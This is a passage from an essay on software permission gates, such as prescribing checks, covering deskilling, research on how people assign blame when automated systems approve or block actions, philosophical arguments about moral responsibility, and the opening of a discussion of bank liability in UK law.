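In this invented case, lost skill accounts for 2 of the 8 extra dangerous orders, and reliance on the gate for the other 6. The hospital should worry mostly about reliance, and extra training would do little good. Training would matter much more if the middle figure were 17. A middle figure of 8 would mean that the doctors had learned something from the gate.

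Patients would need protection throughout. The software could keep checking every order silently and send the dangerous ones to a pharmacist, who would correct them before they reached a patient. Experts would have to review a sample of all orders, because the doctor's skill matters most for errors the software cannot detect. They should also look for needed drugs that nobody ordered.

The trial would need about 78,000 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 dangerous orders per 10,000. It would need more if a few careless doctors wrote most of the dangerous orders. A large hospital could run a trial that size, but a trial of rarer errors might need several hospitals.

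### Remedies

**Practice without the gate.** Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of colonoscopy without AI, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about recent practice supports this approach but does not show how much practice is enough. For a prescribing gate, practising on simulated patients is safer, because real patients would lose a safeguard.

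**Seeded errors.** Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice at spotting something they would otherwise almost never see. In a 2005 laboratory study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

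A hospital could plant mistakes in draft orders and ask doctors to find them before submitting. The software would have to keep every planted mistake from reaching the pharmacy. The laboratory results concern visual search, so they may not carry over to prescribing. Doctors who keep finding fake errors may also start to distrust the real record.

A gate already requires the doctor to decide before she sees the verdict, in a sense, because she submits the order first. To discourage her from guessing, the software could ask her to record what she checked, such as the patient's kidney function, before it shows its answer. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompts to think carefully reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. Those experiments measured how people used advice at the time, not whether they kept their skills over months. The extra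 step would take time on every order, so a hospital would probably want to reserve it for the drugs where a missed error does the most harm.

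## Who feels responsible and who gets blamed

Suppose a doctor orders a drug, the software lets the order through, and the drug harms the patient. The doctor may tell herself that the software should have caught the mistake. Her colleagues, or a jury, may blame her less because a machine had checked the order. *Moral buck-passing* means treating the gate's decision as a reason to feel, or be held, less responsible for one's own action.

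How responsible the doctor feels can differ from how much other people blame her. She may feel blameless and still lose a lawsuit, or blame herself for years after everyone else has excused her. Her own sense of responsibility probably affects how carefully she checks an order, while the blame she expects from others affects whether she will override a block. Whether she deserves less blame is a separate question that can't be settled by surveys.

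### When a machine limits the choices

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a simulated delivery drone to test people's own sense of responsibility. Participants watched ten short videos of drone flights. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the screen then listed six possible actions. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

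In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Among the 274 participants in the analysis, those with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Having two actions instead of six made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt. The number of actions did not change how responsible participants thought the AI's developer was. The result for the AI itself is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results section reports a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

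This suggests that a gate can remove many options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided it leaves them a real choice. Most prescribing gates leave one, since a doctor who can't order daily methotrexate for arthritis can still order it weekly or choose another drug. Software that accepted only one drug for each diagnosis would put her closer to the one-action group. Participants in that group could reject the single action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone.

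However, people can feel responsible without having any control. On the last flight, neither participants with six actions nor those with one could prevent the crash, but those with six felt more responsible for it. A designer could exploit this by offering options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues call these "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy laws that require human oversight, such as the European Union's AI Act.

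The experiment also shows why a designer might want to remove the choice. In this task, the AI's restrictions improved safety only when they left participants a single action. Those participants made better decisions than everyone else, while participants with two or four actions did no better than those with six.

The AI's perfect record makes the result harder to interpret. Participants with only one action available had little chance to crash a drone before the last flight, but participants with a choice could crash one by choosing badly. When the questionnaire asked about "the crash", some participants with a choice may have remembered earlier crashes that were their fault. Because the AI was always right, the experiment also can't show how people feel about obeying a gate that they know is often wrong, as many drug alerts are.

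### How people divide the blame

Judgements of other people seem to follow a different pattern. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a human who worked with either an AI or another human to process loans at a bank. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

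| Who judged, and what went wrong | Human's share when paired with an AI | Human's share when paired with a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observers: falsified financial information | 65 | 51 |
| Observers: filing error | 65 | 54 |
| Observers: discrimination | 64 | 55 |
| Imagined themselves in the team: discrimination (first experiment) | 48 | 41 |
| Imagined themselves in the team: loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 |
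| Imagined themselves in the team: discrimination (fourth experiment) | 56 | 45 |

Participants always assigned the human a larger share of the blame when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. This is the opposite of shifting blame onto the AI, but the mistakes were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by accepting blame. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified finances.

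Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as bound by its instructions and therefore hold the human responsible for any decision that requires judgement. In the experiment that measured this, differences in how free each team member seemed accounted for a little under half of the effect.

The same explanation could mean that people blame a person behind a gate less, because the machine limits what that person can do. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the story described the human as constrained by procedure, but they did not test this. Their scale also made participants divide a fixed total of blame between the human and the software, so the human's share would rise if participants found it odd to blame software, even if they were no angrier with the human.

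### Whether following advice softens punishment

People may punish differently when punishing costs them money. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) first asked one group to choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment. Each point spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

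The table shows the average number of points they spent to punish a selfish choice:

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a human | From an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

The average punishment was 5.41 when there was no advice. Compared with that, following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about 20%, and ignoring generous advice raised it by about 13%. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

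The judges also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser. When the person had followed selfish advice, the judges assigned 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36% to an AI adviser. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it did not appear in the punishments. A researcher who had collected only these ratings might have concluded that following a human excuses people more.

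One likely reason is that two percentage points are too few to change what people will pay to punish. Another is that the rating question covered both parties, whereas the judges could take money only from the person who made the choice. Either way, Nyilasy's experiments measured only ratings, so their results may not predict what an employer or a court would do.

The judges also seemed to punish disobedience itself a little. They spent more points punishing people who had been generous against a human's advice (2.24) than people who had been generous without advice (1.92). An initiator who overrides a gate might therefore attract some disapproval even when the action is good.

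### Cover for judges

If people expect a recommendation to protect them, they may make decisions they would otherwise avoid. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) looked for this effect among Kentucky judges who decided whether arrested people had to pay money bail to leave jail.

The judges already had a score for each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, a score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scores contained the same information as before, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

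Lenient decisions rose by about 50% relative to high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation. Some of that rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the scores, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though their scores could have given judges little new information.

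The proposed explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation. In a 2024 draft, Albright called this "reputational cover". The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the study measured the judges' decisions, not the blame they received or feared. Judges may instead have followed what they took to be state policy. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more cautiously of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

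If judges use algorithmic recommendations to protect themselves from blame, they should follow them more often before elections, when voters are paying attention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. But judges who wanted to look tough on crime would also detain more high-risk defendants before an election without an algorithm.

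Kentucky may also be unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on how AI tools affect bail and sentencing decisions and concluded that the effect is "modest or inexistent".

The worry with a gate is that its approval might offer the same protection from blame as a recommendation. A doctor who would otherwise hesitate to submit a risky order may do so if she thinks the software's approval will protect her.

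### Jurors and doctors who disagreed with an AI

Mock-juror experiments measure that protection more directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

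In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
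| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The last two rows are the most useful for understanding a gate. In both, the doctor gave the same unusual dose and the patient was harmed, so the only difference is whether the AI had backed the dose. The AI's support raised Americans' rating by 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023, and it made no detectable difference among German adults. Among German doctors, it raised the rating by about 0.8 points.

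The smaller American effect in 2023 could mean that people had become less impressed by medical AI, but it could also be because the two experiments recruited participants through different companies. Survey ratings are also very different from verdicts, which a real jury reaches after hearing experts from both sides and debating the case.

These experiments had no group in which the doctor worked without an AI, so they can't show whether a doctor gains protection by agreeing with an AI or loses it by disagreeing. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that helps answer this. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan, such as bleeding in the brain, and they blamed a radiologist more if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said this could leave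 radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality with no AI involved.

The podcast Code & Cure reports that radiologists gained little protection from blame when the AI missed the same abnormality they did. If the same is true of permission gates, a doctor could face more blame for overriding a correct block, yet gain little protection when the gate wrongly approves her order.

Other details changed how mock jurors judged radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Another experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a case in which the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that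 participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once.

### What it costs to override a block

Together, these experiments suggest what an initiator might expect after something goes wrong:

| What happened | Likely blame |
| --- | --- |
| She overrode a block and the gate was right | The most, especially if the action was unusual |
| She obeyed a block and the gate was wrong | Less, especially if the gate favoured standard care |
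| The gate passed her action and was wrong | Perhaps a little less than with no gate |

The first two rows give her a reason to obey blocks that she thinks are wrong. Let *q* be the probability that a block is right. If overriding a correct block would cost her *O*, and obeying a mistaken one would cost her *D*, she will override when

*q* < *D* / (*D* + *O*)

Suppose overriding a correct block and obeying a wrong one would hurt the patient equally. The doctor should then override any block that is less than 50% likely to be right. But if she expects twice as much blame for a bad override as for wrongly obeying, she will override only when the block is less than one-third likely to be right. She will therefore obey a block she thinks is 40% likely to be right, even though the patient would probably do better if she overrode it.

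None of the experiments measures the size of the difference between *O* and *D*, because ratings of reasonableness can't be converted into lost money or careers. The pressure to comply can't be very strong everywhere, since doctors override most ordinary drug alerts. Most of those overrides harm no one, and the doctors know that many of the alerts are wrong. Fear of blame probably matters more when a block is rare and serious and the doctor has to give a reason that a lawyer could later read aloud.

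The direction of the pressure also depends on what the gate blocks. If it blocks an unusual treatment, obeying it keeps the doctor close to standard care, which jurors tend to favour. If it blocks a standard treatment, the experiments suggest the doctor has much less to fear from overriding it. To participants in the 2023 samples, giving the standard dose against the AI's advice seemed about as reasonable as following its advice to give an unusual one.

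A hospital could reduce the pressure to obey mistaken blocks by keeping a record of how often each kind of block is right. If a doctor overrides a kind of block that has been wrong eleven times out of twelve, that record may help a jury understand why. The hospital could also ask her to recheck the patient's chart after a block and note what she found. The experiment with repeated readings suggests that jurors may give her credit for the second look.

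### The moral crumple zone and the moral buffer

People can also be blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France 447, and how the media reported them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control takes the blame for the whole system's failure. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, this protects the technology, while the person working closest to it suffers the consequences.

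This description can apply to a doctor who meets a hard stop at night and can't reach anyone to lift it, or to a pharmacist with 30 seconds to review each prescription. Investigators would find the pharmacist's name on the approval but might overlook the manager who set the workload. The description does not fit a doctor who freely chooses a dangerous drug and gets it past a gate, because she had plenty of control.

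The experiments support only part of Elish's idea. People assigned a larger share of responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI. But they also thought this human had more freedom to act than the AI, and nothing in the story contradicted this. To demonstrate a moral crumple zone, an experiment would have to show that observers blame people even when they know those people had little control. Leib's judges punished people less for following selfish advice, which is to some extent the reverse.

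In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described a different danger, which she called a *moral buffer*. She argued that the screens military operators use to control weapons can distance them emotionally from the people they may kill, and let them treat the computer as responsible for the decision. In the same accident, an operator could feel too little responsibility for this reason and also be blamed too much by other people, as Elish describes.

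The drone experiment gives some support to the idea of a moral buffer, since participants with only one available action felt less responsible. But they also had less control, so their feeling may have been accurate. A machine also screened the options of participants with two actions, and they felt about as responsible as those with six. In the lending experiments, people who imagined working with an AI accepted more responsibility for the mistake, the opposite of what a buffer would produce. However, none of these people thought they had hurt anyone, whereas Cummings was concerned with operators who might kill.

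One more drone experiment could test both ideas. Researchers could use a flight that an operator with six available actions could have saved but an operator with only one could not. They would tell observers how many actions each operator had and let them deduct money from the operator's pay. Equal fines for both operators would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone. To look for a moral buffer, they could have a human supervisor remove the actions for some operators and an AI remove them for others. Both groups would have the same control, so if operators felt less responsible when the AI had removed the actions, the difference would have to come from the machine.

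## Whether moral responsibility can pass to a gate

Experiments can measure how much people blame a doctor whose order passed a gate, but not how much blame she deserves. Philosophers usually say that a person is responsible for something only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing.

### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates both conditions with a case in which Kurt takes John's lunch in a cafeteria. If a bully coerced Kurt, he lacked control, and blaming him no longer seems appropriate. If he reasonably mistook the lunch for his own, he had control but didn't know that he was taking someone else's food. That excuse would be weaker if the lunch box had John's name on it in large letters.

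The encyclopedia treats a responsible person as a proper target of attitudes such as blame, resentment and praise. A prescribing gate does not seem to be such a target. A hospital can repair or scrap the software, but resenting it for a patient's death would make little sense, just as it would make little sense to resent a broken lift. Responsibility therefore can't pass to the gate, though it may fall on the people who built it or decided how strict to make it.

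Their responsibility doesn't automatically reduce the doctor's. If two thieves carry a piano out of a house together, each is to blame for the theft, and catching one doesn't halve the other's guilt. The lending experiments didn't allow for that answer because they fixed the total amount of blame.

### The doctor, the designer and the committee

Suppose a hospital's gate estimates the risk of each drug order. A company designed the model, a hospital committee decided to block orders with a risk above 5%, and a doctor submits the orders.

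| | Doctor | Designer | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A harmful order passes** | Responsible, unless she had good reason to think it safe | Responsible if reasonable testing would have revealed the weakness | Responsible for accepting this rate of misses |
| **A needed order stops** | Responsible only if she didn't try to get it through | Responsible if reasonable testing would have revealed the weakness | Responsible for the strictness of the gate and the difficulty of the override |
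| **A harmful attempt stops** | Responsible for the attempt, if it was deliberate or careless | Deserves some credit | Deserves some credit |

A doctor whose harmful order passes the gate had control over it, since she could have chosen another drug or none. Her excuse has to be that she didn't know the order was harmful, and it fails if the patient's poor kidney results were on her screen. The designer knew nothing about this patient, but may have known that the model performs badly on people with kidney disease.

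People can also be responsible for what they fail to do. The encyclopedia's example is Luke, an indifferent lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown. A doctor resembles Luke if she thinks a block is wrong but accepts it because phoning the pharmacist is a nuisance. If she phones at once but waits an hour because nobody is on duty, the fault lies with whoever created a hard stop without making sure someone was available to lift it.

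When the gate blocks a fatal dose, the patient is safe, but a doctor who ordered it deliberately deserves no credit for that, because she did everything she could to kill the patient. A doctor who mistyped the dose was careless at most.

Once everyone knows about a gate, it can be hard to tell people who want to break the law from people who rely on the gate to keep them within it. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, studies "impossibility structures", government mandates that aim to make a crime practically impossible to commit. He notes that the law would treat a foiled try as a completed attempt. But the try is no longer evidence of a wish to break the law, because a cautious person may now go ahead, counting on the structure to stop anything criminal. For example, a driver who has had two glasses of wine might press the start button to find out whether she is sober enough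 for the car to start.

Rich calls such a person innocent. That seems right only if the structure hardly ever fails. If the driver knows that the detector misses some drunk drivers, she is risking other people's safety.

### "The system allowed it"

After a harmful order goes through, the doctor may say it was acceptable because the system allowed it. She could mean that passing the system's check was evidence that the order was safe, or that it gave her permission and so made the order right.

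A pass is some evidence of safety, but the remaining risk depends on what the doctor already knew. The gate in the methotrexate example missed one dangerous slip in five, which left a risk of about 1 in 5,000 for an ordinary order. Suppose something about an order troubles the doctor, and she thinks it is 10% likely to be dangerous. Of 1,000 such orders, 100 would be dangerous, and the gate would pass 20 of them. If it also passed all 900 safe ones, the doctor would see the same screen as for an ordinary order, but the remaining risk would be 20 in 920, or about 2%, which is roughly 100 times higher.

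The gate may also not check for the problem she is worried about. If she suspects that she has misdiagnosed the patient, and the gate checks only doses and interactions, the risk is still 10% after the pass.

Permission, unlike evidence, depends on the authority of the person giving it. A surgeon's cut would be an assault without the patient's consent, and consent can make it acceptable because patients have authority over their own bodies. A gate can convey this kind of permission only on behalf of someone with the authority to give it. An office door that opens for a badge conveys the owner's permission to enter. A prescribing gate can convey the hospital's permission to send an order to the pharmacy, but the hospital has no authority to make a needless risk to the patient acceptable. Similarly, the code for a nuclear weapon can convey a government's permission to use it, but the government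 has no authority to make needless harm to the victims acceptable.

A block doesn't settle the matter either. It may be good evidence that an order is dangerous, and a doctor should normally respect her hospital's rules, but the patient may still need the blocked drug.

### Fair reliance and negligence

A doctor who repeated all the gate's work would treat fewer patients. Relying on the gate is a fair excuse when its makers have tested it on the kind of error that occurred, the case resembles the ones they tested, and the doctor has no particular reason to doubt its result.

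This excuse largely applies to the Therac-25 operator in Tyler, because her training had given her good reason to trust the machine. Pressing "P" to proceed after an unexplained fault is harder to excuse, even though pauses were routine. Much more of the responsibility belongs to the manufacturer, which assured hospitals that the machine was safe without having properly analysed its safety.

Reliance becomes negligence when the doctor has information that the gate lacks, or ignores a notice that it is out of order. The cost rule's reasoning also applies to her own checks. If looking up a dose takes a minute and the remaining risk of serious harm is 2%, skipping the check is hard to defend. If the risk is 1 in 5,000, she may reasonably spend the minute on another patient. A doctor who gets methotrexate approved by entering a false cancer diagnosis is circumventing the gate, not relying on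 it.

A hospital may try to settle the question in advance by telling doctors they remain responsible for every order. That instruction has some moral force if doctors have time to check the orders. If the hospital sets a workload that makes checking impossible, the instruction mainly protects the hospital.

### Frankfurt's device

The control condition seems to require that a person could have acted differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was a mistake. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he imagines a man, Black, who wants another man, Jones, to do something, such as stealing a painting.

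Black would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits for Jones to decide. He can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face. If Jones is about to decide against stealing the painting, Black will force him to steal it with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his brain. But Jones decides to steal it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

Jones could not have avoided the theft, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that this is because the lack of an alternative played no part in what Jones did. He concludes that a person escapes responsibility for an action "if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise". He adds that a machine could take Black's place.

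Critics reply that Jones still had a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign. This may technically preserve the old principle, but it is hard to believe that Jones is to blame for a theft because his face could have twitched. Jones seems to have had the control that matters because his own decision led to the theft.

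Part of this also applies to a gate that stays silent. If a doctor chose a harmful drug for her own reasons, she can't excuse herself by saying that software could have stopped her and didn't, because she would have placed the same order without it.

The comparison with Jones is weaker if the doctor would not have placed the order without the gate. Jones doesn't know about Black, whereas the doctor knows about the gate and may have skipped a check because of it. In that case the gate helps explain what she did, but it didn't make her do it, so she still can't claim that she lacked control. Her only possible excuse is that she didn't know the order was unsafe, and that depends on whether the gate gave her good reason to think it was safe.

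Black can also guarantee that the theft happens, whatever Jones prefers. A veto can't guarantee an outcome, because it removes only one option. When a harmful order passes, the doctor could have ordered something else, so holding her responsible doesn't require Frankfurt's argument.

A closer parallel to Jones is a doctor who considers daily methotrexate for arthritis, sees the danger and orders it weekly instead. The gate would have blocked the daily order anyway. By Frankfurt's reasoning she still deserves credit, because her own judgement stopped her. She also had more freedom than Jones, because Black would have stepped in before Jones decided, while the gate would have acted only after she had made the wrong decision and submitted the order.

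### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe a version of Frankfurt's device that covers everyone. Their "God Machine", which they first proposed in 2012, is a computer that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, it changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their ever noticing. It doesn't intervene in petty theft and other lesser wrongs. Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever.

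In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British philosopher John Harris objects to making wrongdoing impossible. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that without the freedom to fall, good cannot be a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He would rather give people moral, legal and practical reasons not to do wrong.

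Persson and Savulescu answer with Frankfurt's argument. A woman who never comes close to murder has the same reasons for refraining as she would without the machine, so she deserves the same praise. Harris compares her to someone who doesn't know that the room she is in is locked, and so is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that if the person in the room wants to stay, she stays freely.

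In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) responds with two examples of losses that the victims never discover. Officials secretly cancel a man's passport, but he never tries to travel. A seriously ill patient hoards painkillers in case she wants to end her life. The machine swaps them for sugar pills, but she never tries to take them. Harris thinks that both people have lost a freedom.

Harris is probably right, but Persson and Savulescu can accept this and keep their point about responsibility. If the patient decides to live another month, the decision is hers, whatever the bottle contains. Harris's examples show that a freedom can be valuable even if nobody uses it, which is a reason to object to the machine, but they don't show that people subject to it would be less responsible for what they did.

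The dispute is then about whether that freedom is worth the harm it allows. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should know good and evil if that requires the abuse of a child. They add that people could still learn from committing lesser wrongs. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, also cites Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection is worth such a large loss of autonomy.

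Harris also asks how anyone could regulate or challenge the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts it prevents. But some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would interfere with any members who were about to remove them, so the assembly would not fully control the list.

In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow argues that the machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only against wrongdoing. He draws on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, people are unfree if someone else holds unchecked power over them, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The same concern applies to an ordinary gate if the people it can block cannot contest its rules or find out who sets them.

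In *To Be Human is to Be Better*, Savulescu and Giannopoulou (2025) discuss more realistic devices. Savulescu says that real versions would make mistakes, as courts do, and warns against using heavy surveillance for minor offences. But he thinks researchers should at least explore an ankle bracelet that detects when an adult is about to sexually abuse a child and immobilises the adult until help arrives.

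Most permission gates are closer to that bracelet than to the God Machine, because they stop an action without altering the person's mind. As *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, someone who has lost only freedom of action may still have immoral motives but be unable to act on them. Such a person can still choose wrongly, so they can also still choose rightly. This answers much of Harris's objection, but it also means a gate may prevent harm without making anyone morally better.

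Praise is a harder problem. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people under the machine seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for refraining from grave wrongs. A man who stopped wanting to kill his rival couldn't tell whether he had changed his own mind or the machine had changed it. Someone stopped by a gate at least knows that it stopped her. But if everyone knows that the gate will stop a certain act, outsiders can't tell whether people who never try it are decent or just know they would fail.

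### Losing the chance to disobey

Traditional law forbids conduct, while an impossibility structure prevents it. Rich worries that such structures undermine moral education. When a court punishes a crime, the offender and the public learn that the conduct was wrong. The more offences a structure prevents, the fewer chances people have to learn this way, and a structure that prevented every offence would leave none.

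A gate could also prevent justified crimes. A driver may break the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital, and a captain may enter an embargoed port to escape a storm. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges in such cases, or courts can accept necessity as a defence, but they decide afterwards, when the facts are clearer, while a gate has to allow or block the act beforehand. Emergency access restores some of this flexibility, but people can abuse it, as Rich notes of exceptions generally.

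Disobedience can also change unjust laws. Rich cites the sit-ins of the civil rights movement and the case of Mildred and Richard Loving, whose convictions led the Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967. A law that nobody can break produces no convictions to challenge. People may not even know the government has removed an option, so they may never complain.

These worries matter most when a government uses a gate to enforce a law that many people consider unjust, and little when a hospital uses one to block a fatal dose. When a gate enforces the law, Rich suggests that it keep a meaningful record of its decisions and that people have a real opportunity to challenge the technology. A court could still review a visible block if people had a right to appeal it, though the review might not attract as much attention as a public trial.

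### Responsibility gaps and many hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so none of them meets the usual conditions of responsibility. In 2007 Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon chose to commit an atrocity, he argued, blaming the programmer or the commander would be unfair, and punishing the machine would make no sense.

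A responsibility gap is more plausible when a gate wrongly blocks an action than when it passes a harmful one, because a person chose the harmful action. If a learned model blocks an urgent antibiotic, nobody has decided that this patient should go without it. The doctor wanted to give the drug, the designer didn't foresee the mistake, and the committee never saw the patient.

The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. The methotrexate block is an example, since ISMP, the hospital and the software vendor all have a part in it. If a patient dies at a hospital without the block, each party can blame another. Some of them may well be responsible, but outsiders can't easily learn what each one knew. A hospital can help them find out by recording who approved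 each rule, what error rates the approver had seen and who has to review the rule.

### Who chose the errors

The best reply to the claim of a responsibility gap is that whoever set the threshold chose the mix of errors. In the bank example, a manager who picks the lower threshold accepts about 8,000 more false blocks to stop 200 more frauds. She doesn't know which customers will suffer, but she knows roughly how many, and she could have chosen otherwise. She therefore has enough control and knowledge to be responsible for the policy.

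The person who set the bank's threshold didn't necessarily do wrong. Every threshold causes some errors, and hers may be the best available. She still owes the people it harms a justification, and perhaps some help. She deserves blame if she never measured the errors, counted only the bank's losses, or gave customers no practical way to get a mistaken block lifted.

The reply is weaker when nobody knows the error rates. In the flooded town, the manager couldn't have known how many honest payments the model would stop. But she could have expected unusual payments to come eventually and prepared for them. Susanne Burri similarly argues that a conscientious commander deploys an autonomous weapon only where she can tell that lethal force is permissible, and that a commander who deploys one elsewhere is responsible for the damage. If the company gave the manager false figures, much of the responsibility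 moves to the company.

A gap might still appear if each side relied on the other. Suppose a hospital raises the gate's threshold to reduce false blocks, so the gate misses 40 of every 100 dangerous orders. The committee expects doctors to catch half of those, leaving 20. But the doctors stop checking because they expect the gate to catch anything dangerous, so all 40 reach patients. The committee and the doctors each say they relied on the other's check.

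Neither excuse works by itself. The committee had good reason, from research on automation bias, to expect that doctors would check less, and it could have measured whether they still checked. The doctors could have asked what the gate misses. If the hospital told them that it misses almost nothing, their excuse is much stronger and the committee's is weaker. If the hospital gave them the true miss rate and time to check, both groups are at fault.

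Sometimes nobody will be morally responsible for a bad result. A hospital might test its gate honestly, confirm that doctors still check their orders, and lose a patient to a reaction that no one could have predicted. The same death could have happened on a ward with no software. The family is still entitled to an explanation, and the committee has to consider whether the death justifies changing the threshold.

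## Who is liable in law

A court can order someone to pay a great deal for a gate's mistake even if they did nothing wrong, and some people who deserve blame owe nothing. No general law covers permission gates, so courts apply the existing rules on bank contracts, medical negligence, defective products and personal data. Those rules treat a false pass quite differently from a false block.

### Who pays for a false pass

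In March 2018 Fiona Philipp went to a branch of Barclays twice and told the bank to send a total of £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A fraudster posing as an investigator had convinced her and her husband that they needed to move their savings to safety. The bank phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed it.

Mrs Philipp later sued Barclays, arguing that it should have held her payments because it had good reason to suspect fraud. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). Lord Leggatt explained that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's valid instruction and need not consider "the wisdom or risks" of it. A bank does have to make inquiries if it has reason to think that an agent, such as a company director, is stealing from the company, because the company has not authorised that payment. This duty did not apply to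 Mrs Philipp's payments because she had authorised them herself. Leggatt thought regulators and Parliament should decide whether banks must refund people like her.

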